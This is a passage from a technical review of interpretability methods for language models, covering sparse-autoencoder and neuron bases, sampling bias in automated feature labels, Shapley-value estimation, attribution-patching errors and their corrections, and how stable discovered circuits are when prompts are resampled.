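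Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide the space of activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Several divisions can be good, and each category can be split further. The choice isn't arbitrary, though, since about half of the TopK features in GPT-2 reappeared in nearly every run. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, so stability reflects something the model has learned.

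### Neurons instead of a dictionary

Individual neurons don't have this problem because the model's weights define them, so they are the same for every researcher, seed and sample. Interpretability researchers largely moved away from neurons because many respond to several apparently unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding when arguing for learned dictionaries.

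Several studies from 2026 dispute this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. In October, Cammarata, of Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the main evidence against neurons. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. In Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job.

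In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic supported part of this case in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, using a different measure that considers what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to unrelated inputs but makes the same contribution for both, promoting the word "John" when the text concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel.

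Shone and Dunlap's *Part 2* (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Selected neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the selected neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

Analyzing a model through its neurons also involves approximation. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero in a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A full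 account of one prediction therefore gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron is easy to understand.

Neurons also cover only part of a model. The vector that passes from layer to layer has no comparable natural units, because its coordinates are arbitrary. Researchers' descriptions of neurons also depend on a sample, even though the neurons themselves don't. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire's results were based on and suggested repeating the tests on nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron with one clear function in ordinary text may have another that appears only in such cases.

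## Do explanations built from sampled examples and sampled tests hold up?

Researchers usually name a feature or neuron by having a language model describe a few dozen of the texts that activate it, so the name depends on the choice of texts. Researchers also use sampling to explain a single output. They delete random sets of words from the prompt, record how the output changes and infer which words mattered.

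### How a language model labels a feature

OpenAI researchers introduced automated labelling in 2023, when they had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to SAE features with an open pipeline from the research group EleutherAI:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature activates.
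2. Show a second model 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description and a different set of passages to a scoring model, which predicts whether the feature activates on each one. The score measures how often it is right.

Labelling a million features this way costs about $200. Scoring those labels on 100 passages per label costs about $5,900 in total, which is a strong incentive to keep the tests small.

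The choice of text determines whether a feature has any activations to label. In one SAE with 131,000 features, 15% never activated on the 10 million tokens, compared with 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data.

### The strongest examples and the whole range

Early pipelines showed the labelling model the passages that activate a feature most strongly. For more than 500 features, Paulo and colleagues compared this with sampling passages from the whole range of activations. They tested each label on 100 passages that did not activate the feature and 100 that did, ten from each tenth of the activation range.

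Labels written from the most strongly activating examples were narrow and precise. They were better at ruling out inactive passages but missed many weaker activations. Labels written from examples across the whole activation range caught more of the weaker activations and scored higher on average, though some were too vague to be useful. Showing the labelling model more examples raised scores only slightly. A test with only strongly activating passages would have hidden the weakness of the narrow labels.

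Some recent tests still have that blind spot. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), people used a feature's label to decide which of two similar texts activates it. With the best method's labels, they averaged 43.7 correct out of 50, compared with 25 by chance. But the active text was always a strong example, so the score doesn't show whether the labels cover weak ones.

Sampling schemes still differ between papers. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) sorts activations into 20 bins by strength and draws 100, giving each activation in a bin of n a weight of 1/n^0.9. A bin with 10,000 activations has only about twice the total weight of a bin with 10, so rare strong activations and common weak ones both appear. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten of the strongest examples with five from each quarter of the activation range. It also tests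 labels on harder negatives, which are passages where a similar feature activates but the labelled one doesn't. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes sampling across the range as typical, but *ScopeSAE* (2026), from the same month, uses only the contexts with the strongest activations.

Researchers can label some features without choosing examples. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also derive labels from the weights, by finding the tokens most strongly connected to a feature and checking that each one activates it. This works for features that respond to particular tokens, but not for those that depend on context.

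### A new draw of examples

Even with a fixed sampling scheme, the selected examples vary by chance. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much this variation affects scores for about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B. They used four kinds of score. Detection involves judging whether a feature activates on a passage, fuzzing involves judging whether the marked tokens are the right ones, and simulation involves predicting the activation at each token. Purity measures whether strong activations occur only on the labelled concept.

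The table shows what share of the variation in scores comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means every feature keeps its score, and a value near 0 or below means the scores contain almost no lasting information about individual features.

| Score | New draw, Pythia | New draw, Apertus | Reworded label, Pythia | Reworded label, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
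| Detection | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Purity | −0.01 | −0.08 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Rewording a label changed most scores little, but drawing new examples changed which features scored highest. For every score except fuzzing, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random lists would. With 250 features, two random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average.

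Average scores were much steadier, with Pythia's mean detection score staying between 0.66 and 0.69 across four different collections of text. A new sample can therefore change which of an SAE's features rank as most interpretable without changing the conclusion that its features are fairly interpretable on average. Comparisons between types of SAE are less reliable, because the type explained less of the variation in every score than the choices of text, examples, labelling model and wording did together.

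Averaging over several draws would help in some cases. If r is the value in the table, the average of m draws has a reliability of

m · r / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

Detection needs about 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus to reach 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues count as good. For simulation and purity, r is below zero, so there is no evidence of a stable ranking. This may be because the features differ little in quality.

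### Errors that more examples can't fix

When a researcher estimates a quantity by averaging m independent samples, the expected squared error has two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance/m

Taking more samples reduces the error due to chance, but not the error from looking only at the strongest examples. Suppose that a feature responds strongly to weddings and more weakly to other ceremonies, and that weddings make up a tenth of the texts that activate it. Ten random examples from those texts have a 35% chance of including no weddings, and 40 have a 1.5% chance. But the strongest examples will all be about weddings, whether the researcher takes ten or a hundred, so the label will leave out the other ceremonies.

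Any sample of activating texts has a subtler bias, because it excludes texts on which the feature should have activated but didn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such gaps in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary of about a million features. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 activating texts, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the feature.

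Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation doesn't explain these failures, because human judges who didn't know which texts were which rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. Most well-scored features did respond reliably, but the true share that fail this way could be higher, because Tian and colleagues had already excluded rare features and those that often failed on shortened versions of their own examples.

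This bias matters most for claims that something is absent. If a feature labelled "harmful requests" stays inactive on a prompt, the prompt may still contain a harmful request.

### Agents that test their own labels

An agent can look for such errors by writing new texts instead of relying on stored examples. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system, an agent writes 12 texts that should activate a feature if its label is right and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It runs them through the model, scores the label on seven measures and revises it. One feature's original label was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but the tests showed that it mainly responded to informal French.

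A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Revised labels had an advantage because up to four of them competed with one original. If all five labels were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time by chance. If the four revisions were nearly identical, the figure would be closer to 50%. The individual corrections are better evidence for the method than these rates, and comparing the final label directly with the original on new texts would be better still.

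### Which words mattered

To explain a single output, a researcher can delete words from the prompt and record the effect. The difficulty is that a word's effect depends on which other words are present. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a word's effect over all the possible sets of other words. For word i in a prompt of d words,

Shapley value of i = sum over every set S without i of |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [f(S with i) − f(S)]

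where f(S) is the model's output when it sees only the words in S.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. Suppose a model's score for positive sentiment is 0 without "never" and "fails", −1 with only "never", −2 with only "fails" and 3 with both. The Shapley value of "never" is the average of its effect without "fails" (−1) and with "fails" (5), which is 2. The Shapley value of "fails" is likewise the average of −2 and 4, which is 1. Both values are positive, though each word alone lowers the score, and they don't show that the increase comes from combining the two words.

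The exact calculation needs 2^d model runs, which is about a million for 20 words and 10³⁰ for 100. Researchers therefore run the model on a sample of word sets. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, compared such methods with exact values for 14-token movie reviews, where all 16,384 sets are feasible. The estimators used 1,440 runs:

| Method | Mean squared error |
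|---|---|
| Averaging over random word orders | 0.00062 |
| Boosted-tree stand-in, uncorrected | 0.00036 |
| Linear regression (LeverageSHAP) | 0.000077 |
| Regression with selected interactions (OddSHAP) | 0.000046 |
| Boosted-tree stand-in, corrected (RegressionMSR) | 0.000031 |

The best method had one-twentieth the error of the simplest method for the same number of runs. Researchers can also fit a simpler model, called a stand-in, to the sampled outputs and easily compute its exact Shapley values. If the stand-in can't reproduce the original model, those values will be wrong for the original however many runs the researchers use.

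One method in the comparison assumes that groups of five or more inputs never interact. Its error was about a seventh of OddSHAP's on a set of medical data, where the model was made of decision trees, but 35 times OddSHAP's on the movie reviews, where the model was a neural network. An assumption that is nearly true of one kind of model can therefore introduce a large bias when applied to another.

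### SPEX and ProxySPEX

SPEX looks for combinations of words as well as single ones. It uses the fact that any function of word sets is a sum of coefficients F(T), one for each group of words T:

f(S) = sum over every group T of (−1)^(number of words in both T and S) · F(T)

In the example, the coefficient for "never" and "fails" together is 1.5, larger in size than either word's own coefficient (−1 and −0.5). A long prompt has an astronomical number of coefficients, but in practice a few account for most of the output. SPEX finds them in three steps:

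1. It chooses families of masks, or patterns of deletions, so that the outputs reveal sums of many coefficients. Since few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one large one.
2. It repeats each family with certain words switched from kept to deleted or back. This flips the signs of some coefficients, and the pattern of flips identifies the words in the group. An error-correcting code determines the switches, so a few misleading signs do no harm.
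3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found and searches again for those that overlapped.

For 100 words and groups of up to five, this takes about 20,000 model runs, although there are 75 million groups of exactly five.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of model runs about tenfold while keeping explanations equally accurate. They found that important combinations of words are usually nested. When they removed one word from a strong combination, the remaining words were also among the strongest combinations more than 80% of the time. Boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, learn nested patterns well, so ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs, fits the trees to the outputs, and extracts their coefficients exactly. About 200 coefficients are as accurate as the full set.

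Both papers measure accuracy as the share of variation in the model's output that the explanation predicts on new random masks. On inputs short enough for methods that list every combination to run, SPEX was about as accurate as those methods. On longer inputs, ProxySPEX predicted outputs roughly 15–25% better than a linear model that gives each word a separate effect.

However, random masks delete about half the words, almost always leaving between 104 and 152 of a 256-word review. A high accuracy score is therefore evidence about the model's behaviour on badly damaged text. Adding more masks of the same kind would make the score more precise but no more relevant to the intact review. Butler and colleagues also ran a test that starts from the full text and deletes the words each method ranks highest. Deleting ProxySPEX's choices changed the output over 20% more than deleting the linear model's,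 which is better evidence about the original prompt.

The same procedure works on a model's components. Butler and colleagues treated the attention heads in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B as the inputs and measured accuracy on history questions. Keeping the heads ProxySPEX chose preserved accuracy better than keeping the linear model's choices or the best of 5,000 random sets. Interactions between heads, especially within a layer, mattered more in later layers, so ranking heads by separate scores is riskier there.

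### Correcting the stand-in

Butler and colleagues warn that if the trees don't match the model, the combinations they find may not reflect its reasoning. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, separate this bias from the rest of the calculation:

interaction in the model = interaction in the stand-in + interaction in the difference between them

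Their method, ProxySHAP, computes the first term exactly and can estimate the second from the sampled runs. The second term removes the bias but adds noise. For combinations of up to k inputs out of n, the bound on its variance grows as n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs. With 100 inputs, going from pairs to triples multiplies that bound by 100.

Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of runs is far above n^(k−1). In a test on image–caption pairs with about 60 to 72 inputs, using the correction took ten times as long and didn't improve the result. When runs are limited, a small fixed bias can be better than a large random error. Across their benchmarks, which include exact references for up to 25 inputs, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude.

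### Compressing the data first

Explanation methods for tables and images can't always delete an input. To remove a person's income from a credit model, for example, researchers substitute incomes from other people's records and average the outputs. Each extra record requires more model runs, so they usually use a small random sample of records.

Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, choose the set by kernel thinning instead. This resembles building a coreset, but instead of preserving a clustering cost it aims to minimise the maximum mean discrepancy:

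discrepancy = largest difference, over a class of smooth functions h, between the average of h on the full data and its average on the subset

Baniecki and colleagues proved that the error from using the subset to fill in missing inputs is at most a version of this discrepancy multiplied by the model's largest possible output.

On five data sets with small neural networks, explanations computed from kernel-thinned samples had about 20–45% lower average error than those from random samples of the same size, measured against explanations from the full data. Thinning also roughly halved the spread of the error between repetitions and identified the five most important inputs more accurately. Random sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so matching a 40% reduction would take a random sample 2.8 times as large. This agrees with the reported finding that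 thinning often needs only a half to a third as many model runs. Choosing representative points by clustering gave no consistent benefit.

Thinning 20,000 records to 128 takes less than a second, whereas one explanation method took 30 minutes even with the smaller set. But a subset that small can easily lose rare patterns, as a coreset can.

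## Do gradient estimates pick out the same components as exact interventions?

Sampled tests still need a separate model run each. Gradient methods estimate the effects of thousands of interventions without carrying out any of them, so researchers can trust the results only as far as the estimates match real interventions.

### One intervention on one sentence

Take the prompt "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". A language model should continue with "Anna". To find out which attention heads help it do so, a researcher can use activation patching:

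1. Run the model on the prompt and record its score for "Anna", such as the logarithm of the word's probability.
2. Run it on a contrasting prompt that ends with "Anna gave a ball to", where the right answer is "Tom", and record every head's activation.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace one head's activation with the one from the contrasting prompt.
4. Measure how much the score for "Anna" changes.

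The prompts differ only in who gives the ball, so a large change means that the head carries information about the giver. The researcher repeats steps 3 and 4 for every head. If a is the head's original activation, δ is the difference between its two activations, and M is the score as a function of that activation, the exact effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

### From an experiment to a slope

Taylor's theorem splits this effect into parts:

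Δ = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here ∇M is the gradient of the score at the original activation. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. Attribution patching keeps only the term ∇M · δ. Two ordinary runs of the model give δ for every component and one backward pass gives every gradient, so the number of components barely affects the amount of computation.

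The estimate's error is ½ δᵀHδ plus a remainder of at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L bounds how quickly the Hessian H changes along the path. The estimate grows linearly with δ, but the main error term grows with its square, so the estimate is more accurate for small changes.

Suppose a head outputs a single number, a, and a later head gives "Anna" a share of its attention equal to 1/(1 + e^(−a)). The score is four times that share. On the original prompt a is 3, so the share is 95%. Patching lowers a to −1, which reduces the share to 27% and the score by 2.73. But the curve is almost flat at 3, because the share is already close to its maximum, so the gradient there gives an estimated fall of only 0.72.

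### Where the error arises

The patched head in this example contributes no curvature itself, and neither do real attention heads. Patching replaces a head's finished output, which the model then adds to the vector passed between layers. The nonlinear steps all come afterwards, when the model computes attention weights in later heads, applies activation functions in later neurons, and rescales its vectors.

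A head in an early layer has more of these steps ahead of it. Zhang and Wang estimated L for each layer of GPT-2 and found that the median fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. They found no such steady decline in Gemma 2 2B.

The evidence is less clear for neurons. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of a neuron's activation function with the curvature of the whole path from the neuron to the output. The whole path's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). However, the comparison leaves out how strongly the output depends on each neuron, and the effect of a neuron's own curvature on the output is proportional to this. Their other results suggest that the activation function matters. In Pythia 410M, the median error was 35% when they patched neurons just before the function and 4% when they patched them just after it.

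### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang's correction adds the missing term ½ δᵀHδ. Software can compute Hδ as the gradient of ∇M · δ, without building the whole Hessian. This takes about three times as long as attribution patching. In the example, the correction raises the estimated fall from 0.72 to 2.03.

If δ is large, one correction can overshoot. The multi-step version divides the path from a to a + δ into K equal steps and recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each. This reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². In the example, two steps give 2.99, which lowers the error from 26% to 9%.

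Zhang and Wang tested models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, on three tasks. The name task uses prompts like the one about Anna and Tom. In the other two, the model has to complete a date range with a later year or recall a fact. The table shows the average error for the five most important heads, as a share of the range of exact scores.

| Model | Task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
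|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | Names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia 410M | Names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Years | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the five-step correction removed 82% of the error on the name task but only 8% on the factual task. Before correction, the error also depended more on the task than on the model's size. Across five models, errors ranged from 15% to 22% on the name task and from 42% to 69% on the factual task, with no steady trend on either task as models grew.

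Curvature may not explain most of the factual error. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the path from a to a + δ, should give the exact effect if it uses enough points. Zhang and Wang ran it with ten points on factual tasks in three smaller models. Its errors ranged from 32% to 64%, within about half a percentage point of those from the five-step correction. Because the two methods agree so closely, both have probably converged, and the remaining error might come from a mismatch between how the estimates and the exact measurements were set up. On Pythia's name task, too, increasing the number of points from 10 to 35 didn't reduce the error.

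### Flagging unreliable estimates

A researcher who has only the estimates needs some way to tell which ones are wrong. Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score, which is the size of the curvature term relative to the estimate:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|

A high score means the estimate is unreliable, despite the score's name. The head in the worked example scores 1.8, far above the recommended threshold of 0.3.

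On 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia 410M, this threshold flagged 40% of the estimates, including 89% of those that were off by more than half. Of the flagged estimates, 36% were that far off. These rates imply that about 16% of all estimates were this inaccurate, compared with only about 3% of the unflagged ones. The score is therefore more reliable for ruling out large errors than for identifying them. Most of its mistakes involve components whose activations or effects hardly change. In the other three quarters of components, a bad estimate scored higher than a good one more than 97% of the time.

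The GPT-2 head that ranks 7th by the exact method and 27th by attribution patching shows how the score can help. This head detects repeated words, such as the second "Tom" in the example sentence. Its exact effect is 0.765, but attribution patching estimates it at 0.174. The head's score of 1.32 clearly flags it, and the one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404, which moves the head up to 12th. The corrected top 20 then contains the same heads as the exact top 20, even though this head's estimated effect is still only about half its exact effect.

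Computing the score requires the same Hessian product as the one-step correction, so a researcher who has the score can already correct every estimate. The score is mainly useful for deciding which components need a multi-step correction or an exact intervention.

### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

Instead of calculating curvature, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measure some of the errors directly and use them to correct the other estimates. For a single prompt, their method, Guided-AP, uses 256 exact measurements per layer:

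1. Sort the layer's neurons by the size of their attribution patching estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Measure 64 neurons exactly, eight chosen at random from each group.
3. Find the median error of those 64 and add it to every estimate that remains unmeasured.
4. Use the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

The shift in step 3 works when most errors have the same sign. If four estimates are too low by 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and a fifth is too high by 0.1, the total absolute error is 1.3. Adding the median shortfall of 0.3 to each estimate reduces the total to 0.6, although it makes the fifth estimate worse.

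Guided-AP had a lower average error than using the same computing time only to measure the neurons with the largest estimates. On Gemma 2 9B, the error was 17% lower on the name task, 20% lower on subject–verb agreement and 26% lower on factual recall. On Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, it was 14–18% lower, with exact measurements of only 1% of the neurons in each tested layer.

The 64 neurons have to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the error rose in eight of nine model-task combinations and nearly doubled on two of the three Gemma tasks. Neurons with large estimates have unusual errors, so checking only the top of a ranking reveals little about the errors of the rest.

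Rounding may cause part of the shared error. Each exact effect is calculated by subtracting the same baseline score, so a rounding error in the baseline shifts all of them equally. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the reference scores on the Gemma name task at higher precision, the improvement fell from 17% to 10%. It returned to 16% when they also recalculated the shift at that precision, so rounding can't account for most of the improvement.

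The estimates were already good before these improvements. In a comparison on 30 groups of prompts per task, attribution patching's total error on Gemma's neurons was only 1.4–1.8% of the total size of the exact effects, and Guided-AP lowered it to 0.7–1.2%. It took 1.3 to 2.7 seconds per layer, while measuring every neuron took 53 to 125 seconds.

### Errors that averaging doesn't remove

Researchers usually average a component's effect over many prompts, but this doesn't remove the need for a correction. As with feature labels, more samples reduce only the random part of the error. If a head's estimate is too low by 0.10 on average, adding prompts won't change that.

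Errors can have the same sign across prompts because the same later steps distort each estimate in the same way. In the earlier example, the gradient underestimates the effect on every prompt where nearly all of the later head's attention is already on "Anna".

Zhang and colleagues found such persistent errors in the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. After averaging over prompts, the errors also tended to have the same sign across heads. The sum of the signed errors was 81–96% as large as the sum of their absolute values, so 90–98% of the total absolute error had the same sign. If the signs had been random, the signed errors would have nearly cancelled.

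To correct the averages, Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 groups of calibration prompts and added each measured head's mean error to its average estimate on 100 new groups. On factual recall, this lowered the error by 75% in one model and 79% in the other, although the measurements covered only 13–18% of the heads. Using the measurements' plain averages as the heads' effects, rather than using the measurements to correct the estimates, gave 6 to 15 times as much error.

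The correction can also make estimates worse. It improves a head's average estimate only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. On the name task, it increased Qwen2.5-7B's error by 52%, probably because Zhang and colleagues took measurements where the estimates were largest, and errors there may differ from a head's errors on ordinary prompts. They found no clear benefit on subject–verb agreement.

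### Changing how the model handles nonlinear steps

Relevance patching takes about as much compute as attribution patching, but it replaces the gradient with a coefficient that treats parts of the model as fixed. For example, GPT-2's neurons apply the function x · Φ(x), where Φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The gradient of x · Φ(x) is almost zero near x = −0.75, so any effect that passes through the neuron there nearly disappears from attribution patching's estimate. Relevance patching instead holds Φ(x) fixed at its current value, 0.23, and uses that as the slope.

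*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 name prompts. The table shows each estimate's correlation with the exact effects, first for the combined output of each layer's neurons, then for attention outputs.

| Model | Neurons, attribution | Neurons, relevance | Attention, attribution | Attention, relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
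| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

For the neuron layers of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching was no better than guessing, while relevance patching was nearly perfect. Relevance patching improved on attribution patching by much less in Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested. Within the Qwen2 family, its correlation for neuron layers fell from 0.981 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.622 at 7 billion. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that success on a small model doesn't guarantee success on a larger one.

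Researchers long suspected that layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block of heads or neurons, was a main cause of attribution patching's errors. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this by removing it from GPT-2 Small and briefly retraining the model. This eliminated the error of about 49% in another common shortcut, which estimates a head's direct contribution to the output, but attribution patching didn't improve on 480 name prompts. Baroni and colleagues conclude that other nonlinear steps probably cause its errors, although the retrained model may have compensated by becoming more nonlinear elsewhere.

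In relevance patching, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues changed how gradients pass through normalisation and activation functions but used no special rule for attention, and still got much better estimates in GPT-2. Since removing normalisation didn't help, the activation functions probably cause much of the error in that model.

Attribution patching also failed in one of two robot-control models. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered the written instructions for both models and patched the layers that generate movements. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

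Some of the estimates for π0.5 had the wrong sign. When Wulff and Cangelosi reversed directions in the instructions, such as changing "left" to "right", attribution patching estimated larger positive effects than for any other change, but the exact effects were negative. Leaving out these cases raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they don't fully explain why it was low. The part of π0.5 that generates movements has only 300 million parameters, so attribution patching can also fail on small networks.

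### Value, selection and claim

Attribution patching estimates the sizes of effects most accurately for small components, as the squared error term would suggest. Besides Gemma's neurons, Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 sparse-autoencoder features in each of two layers of GPT-2, and the estimates correlated with the exact effects at above 0.999. Estimates for the most important attention heads are less accurate, with typical errors of 15–69%, so a researcher shouldn't report an uncorrected estimate as the size of a head's effect.

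How well attribution patching identifies important heads depends heavily on the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, it found on average 78% of the five most important heads on the name task but only 46% on the factual task. Choosing five of the model's 1,024 heads at random would find about 0.5%, so even the heads selected on the factual task are a useful starting point, but the selection is too unreliable for a paper to present as the list of important heads.

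More accurate values don't always improve the selection. On GPT-2's year task, the five-step correction did raise the overlap in the top five from 70% to 83%. But Guided-AP made almost no difference to the top ten neurons, because attribution patching already found nearly all of them. Its correction of average effects didn't clearly improve the top ten heads either, even on factual recall, where it removed three quarters of the error.

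Claims that particular components matter are the easiest to protect from approximation error, because a researcher can use gradients to shortlist components and then patch each one exactly. Patching every head in Llama 3 405B on 100 prompts would take 18 hours on the idealised processor from the earlier estimates, but patching a shortlist of 50 would take about three minutes. Patching the shortlist replaces every reported estimate with an exact value and would catch sign errors like those in π0.5.

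A shortlist can't show that no other heads matter, because attribution patching may underestimate an important head and leave it off. Patching a random sample of the remaining heads helps only a little. If 300 of them show no important effect, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the rest have one, but in Llama 3 405B that could still mean about 160 missed heads. Claims about a complete circuit are even harder to support, because they also depend on which prompts the researcher sampled and how the method scores the connections between components.

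## How much does a circuit change when the prompts are resampled?

Researchers usually find a circuit by scoring a model's connections on a sample of prompts and keeping the connections that score highest. A different sample changes the scores slightly, and sometimes these small changes produce a very different circuit.

### From scores to a circuit

Circuit discovery treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and the block of neurons in each layer. An edge links two nodes when the later one reads what the earlier one has written to the vector that passes between layers. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges. Most methods follow the same steps:

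1. Collect prompts for a task and pair each with a contrasting prompt.
2. For every pair, score each edge by how much the output would change if that edge carried the activation from the contrasting prompt.
3. Average each edge's scores over all the pairs.
4. Keep the edges with the largest averages, ignoring sign.
5. Hold all the other edges at their values from the contrasting prompt and check whether the model still does the task. If it does, the circuit is faithful.

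Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that this is a statistical estimate. The target is an edge's average effect over every prompt that expresses the task, and the researcher only has a sample. The cut-off in step 4 then turns small errors in the averages into different circuits. Suppose that a researcher keeps the top three of five edges:

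| Edge | Average over all prompts | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

No score is off by more than 0.02, but the first sample gives the circuit A, B, C and the second gives A, B, D. Their Jaccard index is 2/4, or 0.5.

The risk of a swap depends on how much an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose two edges have average effects of 1.00 and 0.90, and we sample 100 prompts. If each effect has a standard deviation of half its mean, and the two vary independently, the sample puts the edges in the wrong order about 7% of the time. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the error rate rises to 23%.

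### Scoring edges with gradients

Exact scores need a separate model run for each edge on each prompt. Llama 3 405B has about 390 million edges by the same counting method, so scoring them all on one 20-token prompt would take the idealised processor from the earlier estimates about six months.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) therefore applies the gradient shortcut to edges:

EAP score = (change in the sending node's output) · (gradient of the task score at the receiving node's input)

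EAP takes as little compute as attribution patching and is also less accurate for large changes. EAP-IG reduces this error with integrated gradients, which average the gradient as the input moves in small steps from one prompt to the other.

### What resampling does

Méloux and colleagues tested how stable EAP-IG circuits are in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version, using the name task, the year task and subject–verb agreement. In the main test, they used the bootstrap to make 100 new prompt sets, each drawn at random from the original set with repeats. They ran EAP-IG on each set and compared the circuits in pairs. They also tried newly generated data sets and reworded prompts.

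Even the exact effects vary a good deal. On GPT-2 Small, the only model where these were computed, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Both were smaller than for the exact effects, but the mean shrank proportionally more.

The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits.

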